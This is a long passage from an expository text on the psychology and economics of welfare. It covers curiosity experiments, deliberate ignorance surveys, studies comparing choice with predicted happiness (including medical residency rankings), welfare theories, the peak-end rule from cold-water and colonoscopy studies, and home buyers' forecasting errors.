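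People gambled less often when a shock was more likely. At any given level of risk, they gambled more often when they were more curious about the trick or wanted the food more. To test whether curiosity had simply made people too optimistic about winning, the researchers asked another 29 volunteers to estimate their chances before each decision. Curious participants were again more willing to gamble, but their estimates were no more optimistic.

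Another 61 people made similar decisions in a brain scanner, and about half of them saw trivia questions instead of magic tricks. Curiosity again predicted gambling, but less strongly than appetite did. The researchers suggest this was because the long preparations for the scan had made people hungrier. Activity in the striatum, a deep brain region involved in responses to reward, was higher when participants accepted a gamble, whether for food or for an answer.

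These results are good evidence that people will risk some discomfort for an answer they cannot use, but they do not show how people felt when they learned it. Participants made all their decisions before learning any of the secrets, and the researchers did not assess whether curiosity itself was pleasant or unpleasant.

### Three explanations of the same choice

Suppose Ruth risks a shock to find out how a magician made a coin vanish. She may value knowing the answer, as Karim does when he refuses the pill. She may wrongly expect the answer to delight her. Or she may feel an urge to find out, like a smoker's craving, that does not depend on how much she values the answer or expects to enjoy it. These explanations make different predictions.

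| Explanation | Feelings afterwards | Regret | The next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| She values knowing | Good or bad | Little, if she learned what she wanted to know | She gambles again for a new secret |
| She overestimates how good the answer will feel | Worse than she expected | Likely | She gambles less as she learns what answers feel like |
| She has a craving | Good or bad | Likely once the urge has passed | She gambles again when something sets off the urge, even if she regretted it before |

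Hsee and Ruan partly tested the first prediction. Their participants felt worse, which rules out the idea that people always satisfy their curiosity because it leaves them happier. But all three explanations allow for people feeling worse. To support the second one in particular, a researcher would have to compare how people felt with how they had expected to feel.

In experiments that Wilson (2005) describes, people who unexpectedly received a dollar coin attached to a card stayed in a good mood for longer if the text on the card was hard to make sense of. People asked to predict their reactions overwhelmingly preferred the card that was easy to understand, and tended to think it would put them in a better mood. So people can want an explanation partly because they are wrong about how it will affect them.

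This mistake is a less convincing explanation of the Pandora experiments. Asking participants in the insect experiment to forecast how they would feel reduced their clicking, which suggests that many of them had not thought about it. If they had already been relying on a hopeful forecast, being asked for one should have made little difference. The students with the sound buttons clicked about 39 of them on average, even though by the twentieth "?" button a student knows exactly how both sounds feel and has little reason to expect the next one to be pleasant.

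These students also probably placed little value on knowing which sound belonged to the thirty-first button. Boredom may have kept them clicking, but it does not explain why they continued longer than the students with labelled buttons, who had the same dull task. An urge to settle each small question fits this behaviour best. *Metacognition of curiosity* (Kim, Sakaki and Murayama, 2023) claims in its title that people underestimate the "seductive lure" of useless information. That also fits an urge, because people are often surprised by how strong an urge is, whereas they should be able to predict roughly how often they will act on a settled value.

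Lau and colleagues also favour an explanation of this kind, arguing that the prospect of an answer, like the prospect of food, triggers a strong urge that can outweigh the risk of harm. Their main evidence is that activity in the striatum is similar in the two cases, but they admit that this could reflect something else, since the striatum has several functions. Even if the activity does reflect an urge in both cases, the comparison with food does not show that people want answers more than they value or enjoy them, because a hungry person who reaches for a sausage roll usually enjoys it and does not regret it. A later section describes experiments that separate wanting from liking directly.

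The comparison may also be imperfect. People usually value a reward less if it takes more time or effort to get, but the recent study *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* reports that the effort people expect to make does not affect their curiosity. They may still decide not to make the effort. For example, a reader can be as curious about a book in a distant library as about one nearby, but not go to get it.

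Regret would be the most useful thing to measure next, because it could help distinguish valuing an answer from craving it. Measuring mood is not enough, since a person can be upset by an answer and still be glad they asked. Researchers could ask participants whether they wished they had not asked, and then offer them the choice again. If participants regretted asking but kept doing it, that would be good evidence of craving. Those who felt worse but still preferred to know probably valued the knowledge.

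### Refusing free information

People also turn down free information. In *Cassandra's Regret*, Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero call this deliberate ignorance if the person has an interest in the answer. Someone who ignores the results of a vintage-car auction because she does not care about cars does not count.

A survey included 1,016 adults in Germany and 1,002 in Spain, selected to be representative of each country. In Germany, 87.7 per cent did not want to know when they would die, and 89.5 per cent did not want to know when their partner would. Asked to imagine that they were newly married, 86.5 per cent did not want to know whether the marriage would end in divorce. Only 1 per cent of participants consistently wanted to know about all the events in the survey.

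Many people also refused good news. About three-quarters did not want to hear the result of a recorded football match they were watching, according to the British Psychological Society's *Heads in the sand*, and Scientific American reports that more than 60 per cent did not want to know what they were getting for Christmas. The sex of an unborn child was the only item most people wanted to know, though the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *No Spoilers! Most People Don't Want to Know Their Future* reports that 37 per cent preferred not to.

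Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero explain these answers by anticipated regret. They suppose that a person considers how each thing he might learn would change his satisfaction with life, compared with not knowing, and then avoids the largest regret he might feel. In one of their examples, a man of 50 is deciding whether to learn when he will die. News of an early death would lower his satisfaction by 50, news of an average lifespan would leave it unchanged, and news of a long life would raise it by 20. He does not ask, because he could regret asking by as much as 50 but not asking by at most 20. A man of 20, for whom the changes are −10, 0 and +10, would be indifferent.

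The theory predicts that people become less willing to know about an event as it approaches, and older adults were indeed less likely to want to know when and how they or their partners would die. But the theory's rule ignores probability, so the man of 50 would refuse to know even if he were almost certain to hear good news. That seems more cautious than many people would be. The theory uses such a rule because people can seldom estimate the chance of an event such as divorce.

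These are answers to hypothetical questions, but people also refuse real information. When the former East Germany's secret police files were opened in 1991, about 40 per cent of adult citizens believed there was a file on them, according to *Uncertainty about paternity*. More than half of these people never read theirs. Some told interviewers they expected to be upset or to fall out with people if they learned that friends or relatives had spied on them.

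The same person can refuse to learn one thing and risk shocks to learn another, because people can care about both their feelings and knowledge. *The demand for and avoidance of information* proposes a single theory of the two behaviours, in which people seek or avoid information partly because they expect to find it pleasant or painful. The formula for Karim's evenings also allows for both. Suppose that learning a magician's secret would reduce his pleasure by 1 unit and give him knowledge worth 3, while learning the date of his death would reduce his pleasure by 50 and give him knowledge worth 20. He would find out the secret but not the date, although he gives knowledge the same weight in both cases.

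His refusal would therefore be evidence that he expects the date to upset him, but not that he places no value on knowing it. It would also be weak evidence of how he would actually feel, because if he never opens his file, he cannot find out whether he could have read it calmly. A student who clicks on a few buttons, by contrast, soon learns what the sounds are like.

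## Surveys that ask separately about choice and happiness

Before the evening, Ruth's friend could have asked her which option she would choose and which she expected to enjoy more. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) asked people both questions about imaginary decisions.

In one scenario, respondents compare two jobs. The first pays $80,000 a year and allows about 7.5 hours of sleep on a work night. The second pays $140,000 but has unusual hours and allows only about 6 hours of sleep. Respondents say which job would give them a happier life as a whole and which they think they would choose.

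The researchers surveyed 2,699 people: 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a nationally representative telephone sample of 1,000 American adults, and 633 students at Cornell University. Most answered both the choice question and the happiness question, and overall their two answers agreed 83 per cent of the time. When the options were the two jobs, the answers agreed for 92 per cent of the telephone sample, 87 per cent of the patients and about three-quarters of the students.

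When respondents' answers about the jobs disagreed, they nearly always chose the higher salary over the job they expected to make them happier. In Denver, 12 per cent expected to be happier with more sleep but would take the higher salary, and only 1 per cent said the opposite. The table gives the students' mismatches for all ten of their decisions, leaving out students who expected to be equally happy either way.

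| Decision | More common mismatch | Share | Opposite mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| More sleep or more pay | Happier with sleep, would take the pay | 23% | 1% |
| Concert or a friend's birthday dinner | Happier at the concert, would go to the dinner | 15% | 7% |
| $105,000 (colleagues earn more) or $100,000 (colleagues earn less) | Happier with $100,000, would take $105,000 | 14% | 2% |
| Fame as an artist after death or more pay now | Happier with the fame, would take the pay | 17% | 8% |
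| Apple or orange | Happier with the apple, would take the orange | 3% | 2% |
| Two hours a week shelving books or a $15 fee | Happier paying, would shelve books | 14% | 5% |
| Staying up with friends or going to bed | Happier going to bed, would stay up | 17% | 6% |
| Family gathering or saving a $500 air fare | Happier at the gathering, would save the money | 12% | 5% |
| Selective, isolated college or less selective, sociable one | Happier at the sociable one, would pick the selective one | 22% | 3% |
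| Interesting internship or boring one that helps to get a job | Happier with the interesting one, would take the boring one | 35% | 3% |

The researchers included the fruit as a check on their method. An apple and an orange differ mainly in how much a person enjoys them, so the answers about choice and happiness should match, and they nearly always did. Happiness generally predicted choice less well in the last four decisions, which resemble ones that students had listed as important in their own lives.

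In all seven decisions that involved money, including two that only the Denver patients saw, people favoured the money more when choosing than when predicting their happiness. This matters to economists who use happiness surveys to price things that nobody sells. Suppose living near friends adds as much to people's happiness as $20,000 a year. If money counts twice as much in their choices as in their happiness, while friends count equally in both, people would give up only $10,000 a year to live near them. The price calculated from happiness would then be double the one calculated from choices.

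### Choosing against one's own forecast

Each student gives both answers before either internship begins, so the survey excludes the explanation that she chose the boring one because she wrongly expected to enjoy it. In the notation used for Ruth's evening, a student who chooses A while expecting to be happier with B has F(A) < F(B). Her forecast may be wrong, but that can't explain why she chooses against it.

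She may care about something other than her happiness, or she may choose against her own judgement. To separate these explanations, the researchers also asked many respondents which option they would *want* themselves to choose. In 28 per cent of cases, this differed from the option they thought they would choose. Some of the students who would stay up with their friends presumably wished they had the discipline to go to bed. But things other than happiness still helped to explain people's choices when the researchers excluded these cases, or used the wanted choices instead of the predicted ones. Only 7 per cent of students said that any mismatches in their answers were mistakes, although 23 per cent thought they would regret them.

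Respondents were also predicting their own choices, and they could have been wrong. A student who says she would take the boring internship might take the interesting one if she had both offers. Asking each person both questions may also have encouraged people to look for a contrast between them. When the researchers asked each person only one question, the average gap between the share choosing an option and the share expecting to be happier with it fell from 10.8 to 7.4 percentage points. So asking both questions probably exaggerates the gap but does not account for all of it.

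The 83 per cent agreement does not mean that 83 per cent of people care only about happiness, because people who also care about other things can still choose the option they expect to make them happier. Suppose an artist would give up a little happiness for money. If a commercial career pays $42,000, he expects to be happier pursuing posthumous fame, and he chooses that. If it pays $100,000, he expects to be happier with the commercial career, and he takes it. Only at some salary in between does he take the money while expecting to be happier pursuing fame. Benjamin and colleagues asked some of the Denver patients about this choice at three salaries. At any one salary, about 12 per cent gave mismatched answers, but among those whose answers moved consistently with the salary, 22 per cent did so at least once.

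### Purpose, control, family and status

The students also compared the options on eleven other aspects of life, such as health, romance and sense of purpose. Benjamin and colleagues estimated how well each aspect predicted choice among people who expected the same happiness from an option. Sense of purpose was the strongest predictor. A one-point rise on its seven-point scale went with a 0.12-point rise on the six-point scale for choice. The next strongest were control over one's life and the happiness of one's family, at 0.08 each, and then social status, at 0.06.

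The figure for the student's own happiness was 0.46, much larger than any of these. Happiness alone explained 38 per cent of the variation in choices, the other eleven aspects alone 21 per cent, and all twelve together 41 per cent. For the two internships, however, adding the other aspects to happiness raised the share explained from 24 to 37 per cent.

These estimates may overstate the influence of happiness on choice. A job that gives someone a sense of purpose will often make her happier too, so it is hard to separate the influence of purpose on her choice from that of happiness. The researchers also note that leaving out any factor that makes an option both happier and more attractive in other ways would inflate the weight on happiness. Even so, it would be surprising if happiness mattered little, given how closely it tracked choice in nearly every decision.

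### Medical students ranking hospitals

The same four economists then studied a real decision in *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (Benjamin, 2014). They surveyed 561 students from 23 American medical schools who were about to start a residency, a period of hospital training that lasts three to seven years. Students interview at several programmes and submit a ranking to the National Resident Matching Program, which assigns them to hospitals. Its algorithm gives them almost no reason to misstate their preferences. The surveyed students answered after submitting their rankings but before learning the results, so they had much the same information as when they chose.

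Students listed their top four programmes and rated each from 1 to 100 on three measures of well-being: how happy they would feel on a typical day, how satisfied they would be with their lives, and where they would stand on a ladder from the worst possible life for them to the best. They also rated nine features of each programme, such as its prestige and their likely social life there.

The researchers estimated how much each feature influenced the submitted ranking, then repeated the calculation with the rankings implied by each measure of well-being. In the submitted rankings, prestige had a coefficient of 2.5 per 100 points. If two programmes differ only by 20 points of prestige, the chance that a student ranks the more prestigious one higher is therefore e^0.5 / (1 + e^0.5), or 62 per cent. For expected happiness on a typical day, the coefficient was 0.0 and the chance is 50 per cent,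 so students did not expect prestige to make their days happier.

The next table gives the weights of six features, scaled so that a feature of average importance has a weight of 1.

| Feature | Submitted ranking | Happiness on a typical day | Life satisfaction | Ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prestige and status | 1.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Desirability for partner | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Career prospects | 1.7 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
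| Location | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Social life | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Life seeming worthwhile | 2.4 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.2 |

These weights determine how much of one feature would make up for the loss of another, which economists call a marginal rate of substitution. Students would give up more than one and a half points of social life for a point of prestige, judging by their submitted rankings. The ladder weights imply that they would give up about a quarter of a point, and the daily happiness weights imply that they would give up none.

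By their own forecasts, the students did not value prestige simply because they expected it to make them happier later. The researchers asked them to forecast their happiness in the first ten years of their careers, in the rest of their careers and after retirement. The researchers then combined these forecasts with happiness during the residency, choosing the combination that best predicted the submitted rankings. Prestige still had a weight of only 0.2.

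Although the weights differ, the rankings often agree. In 71 per cent of comparisons between two programmes, leaving out ties, students expected to be happier day to day at the one they preferred. The rankings can agree because a programme with more prestige and a better social life ranks higher on either set of weights. The difference in weights matters when a student must trade one feature for another. Suppose programme A has 20 points more prestige than programme B, and B has a social life 15 points better. With the weights for choice, A gains 28 from its prestige and B gains 12 from its social life, so A ranks higher. With the weights for daily happiness, A gains nothing and B gains 30, so B ranks higher.

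Only about 18 per cent of the students contacted took part, and those who did may be unusual. They also reported their rankings before rating their happiness, which would tend to exaggerate the agreement between the two. Seventeen per cent said their submitted list was not their true order of preference, often because of family or location, but leaving these students out did not change the conclusions.

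### What people take happiness to mean

The ladder agreed with the submitted rankings in 80 per cent of comparisons without ties, compared with 77 per cent for life satisfaction and 71 per cent for happiness on a typical day. Similarly, in the 2012 survey in Denver, choices conflicted with predicted life satisfaction 11 per cent of the time and with each of two happiness measures 17 per cent of the time.

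The ladder is probably the worst of the three measures for learning about pleasure, though an economist who needs a substitute for choices might favour it. A student who values prestige can consider a famous hospital part of the best possible life for her without expecting to feel any better there. The ladder may agree with choice partly because people can include things they care about besides how they feel.

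Even the word "happiness" may cover more than pleasure. In the 2012 survey, happiness predicted choice less strongly when researchers asked about it alongside the eleven other aspects than when they asked about it alone. This may be because people interpret "happiness" more narrowly when "purpose" and "fun" are listed separately. If so, the gap between happiness and choice depends partly on how broadly people interpret the word.

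Ferreira's *Which choices merit deference?* describes another 2014 study, in which Benjamin and his colleagues avoided this problem by asking American adults to make hypothetical trade-offs between more than 100 aspects of well-being, two at a time. Being a good, moral person who lives by their own values came fourth among the personal aspects, and being the person they wanted to be came twenty-second. Nozick's second reason for refusing the experience machine was that we want to be a certain sort of person, and these answers suggest that many people do.

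### Which ranking shows welfare

Suppose a medical student ranks a prestigious hospital first but expects to be happier at another. Which would be better for her? *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli, 2025) distinguishes three versions of the view that people are well off to the extent that they get what they prefer. The first counts the preferences they actually have. The second counts preferences they can form with accurate information and careful judgement. The third counts those they would have with complete information and unlimited powers of thought.

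Fumagalli defends the second version, which relies on the preferences of people who are reasonably well informed and consistent. Actual preferences can rest on false beliefs, as Romeo's did when he took poison because he thought Juliet was dead. Complete information might change someone so much that her new preferences would no longer be a guide to what is good for her. Fumagalli argues that the standard for being reasonably well informed and consistent can vary with the person and the choice. Critics reply that nobody can decide how much information is enough without making a value judgement.

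The example of the medical students supports this view. They had visited the hospitals, taken advice and thought about the decision for months. If one of them knows that the prestigious hospital will make her days no happier and still wants to go there, the only objection to her choice seems to be a theory that she should care only about how happy her days are.

American women have reported less happiness since the 1970s, although they have gained political and economic freedoms. A pilot question in the 2012 survey asked students whether they would rather live in a world with these freedoms or one without them. Among the students who chose the world where they expected to be less happy, more chose the one with the freedoms. Someone who measured welfare by happiness alone might conclude that the freedoms had made women worse off, against the considered judgement of many of the women themselves.

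Hedonists reply to the experience machine that people can prefer things for reasons that have nothing to do with their own good, and the same reply applies here. A man may choose the world with these freedoms because he thinks it is fairer to women. A student may rank a hospital first because it suits her partner. The theory implies that getting the place makes her better off just because it satisfies her preference, even if she is miserable there. It would be more natural to say that she made a sacrifice for him. According to Ferreira, Hausman avoids this difficulty by treating preferences only as evidence of welfare, and only when they are self-interested, informed and competently considered. On that view, the student's ranking is poor evidence of her own welfare to the extent that she was thinking of her partner.

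The hedonist can also say that the mismatches are mistakes. Christopher Hsee and colleagues argued that when people choose, they give too little weight to their feelings and too much to things that seem rational, such as salary. This may well explain some of the preference for money, but it is less convincing as an explanation of choices made for purpose or family. Very few of the Cornell students thought they had made a mistake. If the hedonist says they were mistaken simply because they chose less happiness, he is assuming that only happiness is good for them.

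### Choices that people would repeat

Ferreira proposes counting only the choices that people would want themselves to repeat. Suppose a woman chooses an apple for next week's snack, but when the time comes she takes a Snickers bar. In an experiment Ferreira cites, 62 to 82 per cent of people who had chosen a healthy snack in advance changed their minds in this way.

A rule that counts only consistent choices can't determine which snack was better for her, because she chose each one once. A rule that counts only careful choices would probably rank the apple higher, assuming she chose the chocolate on impulse. Ferreira would ask her afterwards. If she would choose the Snickers again but not the apple, the Snickers was better for her as she now sees it.

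Under Ferreira's rule, observers should be more cautious when people reject their own behaviour. More than half of smokers in Great Britain, for example, say they want to quit, yet they keep choosing to smoke. Ferreira says an observer should therefore suspend judgement about whether they would be better off quitting. He suggests that a government could offer them free medical help without banning cigarettes.

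People's answers can depend on when they are asked. Ferreira imagines a woman who loved a theatre matinee last Wednesday but has a hangover this Wednesday and does not want to go again. Her friend would be right not to invite her today, but wrong to conclude that she won't want to go next week. Ferreira recommends asking people when they are well informed and have had time to reflect, and reminding them of later consequences.

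His proposal is a sensible way to respect people's judgement about their own behaviour. It would help Ruth's friend tell whether she had meant to spend the evening on mathematics or had just failed to stop. But Ferreira acknowledges that such answers don't measure the quality or intensity of an experience. A medical student could confirm that she would choose the prestigious hospital again and still expect her days there to be worse.

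### Norma and the shared money

A choice can mislead an observer even when the person would gladly repeat it. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* (Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky, 2024) describes a case from the economists Botond Koszegi and Matthew Rabin in which Norma has to divide a sum of money between herself and a friend. She would love to have all of it, but she can't bear to be responsible for leaving her friend with nothing, so she divides it equally. She hopes someone else will make the decision for her and give her everything.

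Her welfare depends on the outcome and on what she could have done instead. If *X* is the set of possible outcomes and *x* is the one she gets, a simple formula is

U(X, x) = u(x) − [the highest v(y) for any y in X − v(x)].

Here *u* is how much she values the outcome itself and *v* is how virtuous it is. The part in brackets is a penalty for falling short of the most virtuous option available. Suppose *u* is 10 and *v* is 0 if she has all the money, and *u* is 6 and *v* is 7 if she shares half.

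| Situation | Norma's welfare |
|---|---|
| She chooses and shares equally | 6 − 0 = 6 |
| She chooses and keeps everything | 10 − 7 = 3 |
| Someone else gives her everything, and she has no say | 10 − 0 = 10 |
| Someone else imposes an equal split, and she has no say | 6 − 0 = 6 |

Letting Norma hand the decision to someone who will give her everything does not help. If she accepted, she would still feel responsible, because she could have shared the money, and her welfare would be 3. She therefore turns the offer down and shares equally. An observer who knew only her choices would conclude that an equal split was best for her in every situation, but she would be better off if someone gave her all the money without offering her a choice.

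Now suppose Olga feels no guilt and values an equal split at 13 and having everything at 10. She makes the same choices as Norma, because Norma's choices depend only on the sum of *u* and *v*, which is also 13 for sharing and 10 for keeping everything. But giving Olga all the money would make her worse off than giving her half.

Sharing is best for Norma if she has to choose, so she is not making a mistake. The observer wrongly assumes that "having all the money" is the same option whether she takes it or someone gives it to her.

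Bernheim and colleagues try to recover preferences like hers by combining choices with reports of feelings.

1. They ask people what they expect to feel under each option, including guilt, pride, happiness and satisfaction with the money.
2. They use people's choices to estimate how much weight each feeling carries.
3. They ask what people would feel if someone else decided, and apply the same weights to those feelings.

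If Norma's choices show that guilt matters a lot to her, and she reports no guilt when someone else decides, researchers can use the method to infer that she would like someone to give her the money.

The researchers tried this online with 2,740 people. Some participants divided money with a partner, and others considered divisions that a computer made for them. In the main version, the researchers estimated that people were better off with any given division if the computer chose it, especially if the division was unequal. Choices therefore exaggerated how much people gained from an equal split, and could even suggest that they would rather be given an equal split when they would rather be given an unequal one.

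Guilt about being responsible does not seem to be the whole explanation. In another version, participants learned that the computer had picked at random from a set of possible divisions. They were no more responsible for an unequal division than in the main version, yet they were no better off with it than if they had chosen it themselves. Knowing about the alternatives may have been enough to make them enjoy the unequal division less.

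The study also found that ranking the options by happiness and satisfaction alone did not match people's choices. Other feelings mattered too, which is a reason to ask about more than happiness. But the method still describes each option only by the feelings it produces. Suppose Karim shares his money because he wants his partner to have some, and also feels proud of sharing. The method may treat his concern for his partner as a desire for pride. If the computer then makes the same division, Karim feels no pride, and the method will count the outcome as worse for him, even though his partner has the money he wanted her to have.

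## Mistaken choices in cold-water trials, house buying and dopamine experiments

The medical students who ranked a famous hospital first did not expect its fame to make their days happier, but people can also choose the less pleasant option without knowing it. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) imagine a patient with severe amnesia who has two toasters. One works normally, and the other gives him a painful shock whenever he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he doesn't mind which toaster he uses. An observer who relied on his choices would conclude that the two are equally pleasant.

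The patient chooses the shock because he can't learn from it, not because he values anything about it. People with ordinary memories make similar mistakes when they misremember an experience or have to guess what a new one will be like. They may also feel drawn to something regardless of what they expect from it.

### A longer trial with a milder end

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues asked volunteers to put a hand in painfully cold water. In the short trial, volunteers kept the hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds and then dried it with a warm towel. In the long trial, they kept the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds and then for another 30 while the experimenter secretly warmed the water to 15°C. The warmer water was still painful, but less so for most people. Half of the volunteers did the short trial first. All of them expected a third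 trial, and the researchers let them choose which of the first two to repeat.

The long trial contained all the pain of the short one and another 30 seconds of pain. Yet 22 of the 32 participants in the main experiment, or 69 per cent, chose to repeat the long trial. Participants had rated their pain from 0 to 14 during both trials. For 21 of the 32, it fell by at least two points in the extra 30 seconds, on average from 8.5 to 4.4. Of these 21, 17 chose the long trial, but only five of the other 11, who felt little improvement, did. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 37 people who did not record their pain, 65 per cent chose the long trial.

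Kahneman and colleagues found no sign that these people valued something about the long trial, such as the chance to prove that they could bear it. All the participants pulled their hands out as soon as they could, and none described the last 30 seconds as pleasant. Relief was stronger after the short trial. Most participants could also say correctly how long each trial had lasted. When the researchers described a short and a long trial to people and asked them to compare the two directly, nearly everyone chose the short one. The participants who had gone through the trials seem not to have made that comparison. They chose the trial they remembered with less dislike.

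Practice does not seem to correct the mistake. In a later experiment, people heard ten seconds of an unpleasant noise at 78 decibels, and then the same noise followed by four seconds at 66 decibels. They tended to ask for the longer noise again, and kept doing so over ten decisions. This is a problem for Ferreira's proposal to trust the choices that people would want to repeat, because a person who relies on the same faulty memory will want to repeat the same mistake.

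### Peaks, ends and duration

The peak-end rule describes the error. People remember an unpleasant episode as roughly as bad as the average of its worst and last moments. How long the episode lasted makes little difference, a pattern psychologists call duration neglect. The rule also applies to pleasant episodes, with the best moment in place of the worst.

Fredrickson and Kahneman tested the peak-end rule with pleasant short films, such as views of a coral reef, and unpleasant ones, such as an amputation. Each film had a version lasting about 45 seconds and one lasting about two minutes. Viewers turned a knob to show how they felt as they watched, and later rated each film as a whole. The peak-end average correlated with these ratings at 0.77 for the pleasant films and 0.69 for the unpleasant ones. After the researchers controlled for this average, the correlation between the ratings and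 the films' duration was close to zero.

The same pattern appeared among patients in a Toronto hospital who were having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube. They reported their discomfort every minute. The examinations lasted 23 minutes on average and varied widely in length, but length had a correlation of only 0.03 with how bad the patients later judged them to be. The peak-end average had a correlation of 0.67 with those judgments. In a trial with 682 patients, doctors left the tube in half of the patients for about a minute after finishing the examination. The extra minute was mildly uncomfortable, but these patients remembered the procedure as less unpleasant than the other patients did. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined the results of many studies and found a large peak-end effect, stronger than the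 effect of duration.

Ruth's past experience can help her choose what she enjoys, but only through what she remembers of it. If she solves a hard problem in the last five minutes of a miserable evening, she may remember the evening fondly and spend the next one the same way.

### Adding up the moments

To call the choice of the long trial a mistake, an observer needs a way to measure how good or bad a whole episode was. Kahneman and his co-authors propose recording how each moment feels, with positive numbers for pleasure, negative numbers for pain and zero for neither, and then adding up the numbers. Suppose a participant's pain stays at 8 for the first 60 seconds of either trial, and in the long trial it then falls steadily to 4 over the last 30 seconds, averaging 6 over that period.

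| | Short trial | Long trial |
|---|---|---|
| Total pain | 8 × 60 = 480 | 480 + 6 × 30 = 660 |
| Peak-end average | (8 + 8) / 2 = 8 | (8 + 4) / 2 = 6 |

The long trial gives her 180 more units of pain, but she remembers it as the milder of the two.

These sums assume that a pain of 8 is twice as bad as a pain of 4, which is hard to establish. The general method relies on three axioms and does not require this assumption.

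1. Adding a period that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant does not change the total.
2. Making a moment feel better never lowers the total.
3. Replacing one part of an episode with a part that is better on its own makes the whole episode better.

Kahneman and colleagues prove that, given some technical conditions, the axioms hold if and only if total utility ranks episodes by

∫ v(u(t)) dt,

where u(t) is the rating at time t. The function v converts ratings into amounts that an observer can add together. It never decreases as the rating rises, and it gives zero to a neutral moment. If equal steps on the rating scale already stand for equal differences in feeling, the observer can leave v out and add the ratings themselves.

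The first two axioms are enough to show that the long cold-water trial was no better than the short one, however much worse 8 is than 4. By the first axiom, adding 30 neutral seconds to the end of the short trial leaves its total the same. Making those seconds painful turns the short trial into the long one, and by the second axiom this cannot raise the total. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) had already written that this rule, that more misery should make an experience worse, has the force of a logical principle.

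The third axiom is more doubtful. It implies that the order of moments does not matter, so a life that begins in misery and ends in joy has the same total as the reverse. Yet order sometimes affects enjoyment. A long afternoon walk is less attractive to someone who has played tennis all morning. *Back to Bentham?* replies that her tired legs already lower the ratings she gives during the walk, so the sum includes the effect. That deals with tiredness, but not with someone who wants her life to improve over time and cares about this separately from how each day feels. In *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, Mitrouchev (2023) considers the most troubling parts of the theory to be that it allows moments to be added up and that it weights early and late ones equally.

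### When more pleasure is not the aim

Although their title invokes Bentham, Kahneman and his co-authors do not claim that people should always choose the option with the highest total utility. Their method applies where "a separate value judgment designates experienced utility as a relevant criterion". That judgement is easy for the cold-water trials, because participants gained nothing from the extra 30 seconds. It would be wrong for a marathon, because a runner may be in pain for most of four hours and still have excellent reasons to enter again.

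It is also hard to say where an episode ends. After a safari in Kenya, people show their photographs and tell stories for years, and an observer who measured only the trip would miss that enjoyment. A colonoscopy may affect a patient's health long after the discomfort is over. The researchers prolonged the procedure partly because they hoped patients with a milder memory of it would be more willing to come back. If every after-effect counts, the observer may have to add up the rest of the person's life, which nobody knows how to do. That is a good reason not to judge most choices by the pleasure of a single episode, but it hardly justifies choosing the long cold-water trial, since thirty seconds in cool water is unlikely to change the rest of anyone's life.

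Doctors face this problem in practice. Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, asks whether they should prolong a painful procedure if the patient will suffer more but judge it less bad afterwards. Perrett (1999), in *Preferring more pain to less*, argues that this is not a serious ethical dilemma. An extra minute of mild discomfort seems worthwhile if the milder memory brings a frightened patient back for a test she needs, but the benefit to her is harder to see if she will never need another test.

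Kahneman came to doubt that moment-to-moment pleasure is what people want. Mitrouchev quotes a 2018 interview with the Israeli newspaper Haaretz in which Kahneman said he had gradually become convinced that "people don't want to be happy" in the sense he had studied. He said that they want to be satisfied with their lives, and that this depends on what they remember and the story they tell about themselves.

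If he was right, some apparent mistakes are not mistakes. A couple who drive six hours through the rain to watch two minutes of an eclipse may know they would have more fun at home, but want to have seen it. Their choice is then like Karim's. But this does not explain the cold-water trials, because the participants already had both memories and were choosing which pain to feel again. People also do not want the longer trial once they compare the two directly.

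Mitrouchev also argues that there is too little evidence of a gap between what people choose and what they experience to give up choice as a measure of welfare. The evidence from memory experiments is narrow. Kahneman and colleagues point out that their experiments used short episodes in which people sat passively, and that none mixed pleasure with pain. A woman deciding whether to stay in her job can consider more than its worst day and its last. The experiments show that people can choose to repeat the more painful of two experiences they have already had, but not how often they do so outside a laboratory.

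### What home buyers expected

Most people who buy a house have to predict how they will feel after years of living in it. Psychologists call this affective forecasting, and research suggests that people tend to overestimate how strongly and for how long an event will affect them.

Odermatt and Stutzer (2022), in *Does the Dream of Home Ownership Rest Upon Biased Beliefs?*, compared forecasts with results in a yearly survey of the same Germans. Respondents rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, and in many years they have also predicted their rating in five years' time. The study followed 839 tenants who had moved into a home of their own and said they moved because they had bought it. It compared each buyer's answers with those the same person gave at least four years before the move, so someone who is always too optimistic would not count as having made a mistake specific to the house.

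| When buyers made the forecast | Rise they expected in five years | Rise they reported about five years later | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the four months before moving | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| In the first four months after moving | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Five to twelve months after moving | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

An error of 0.25 points is more than a third of the difference in satisfaction between having a job and being unemployed. The buyers were right to expect an improvement, since their satisfaction in the first four months was 0.42 points above its earlier level. But they wrongly expected most of this gain to last. Buyers who had moved six or more years earlier were still above their starting level, but by only 0.18 points.

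Kahneman and colleagues suggest that people make such errors because they judge a lasting condition by the moment of entering it. When they imagine how a paraplegic feels, they think of the accident rather than an ordinary day years later. A house buyer may similarly think of the day she gets the keys. People may also err by paying attention to the wrong features. Odermatt and Stutzer describe a study in which students predicted how happy they would be in different dormitories. The students gave far more weight to the buildings than to the social life, although the social life turned out to matter more.

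Moving house accounts for some of the error, but probably not all of it. Tenants who moved to another rented home were also too optimistic after the move, by 0.10 to 0.15 points, though not before it. People who became owners without moving showed no rise in satisfaction and made no error. When the researchers included everyone who had become an owner, for whatever reason, the errors were smaller, and those made before the purchase were no longer clearly different from zero. People who moved in order to own a home therefore made the largest errors.

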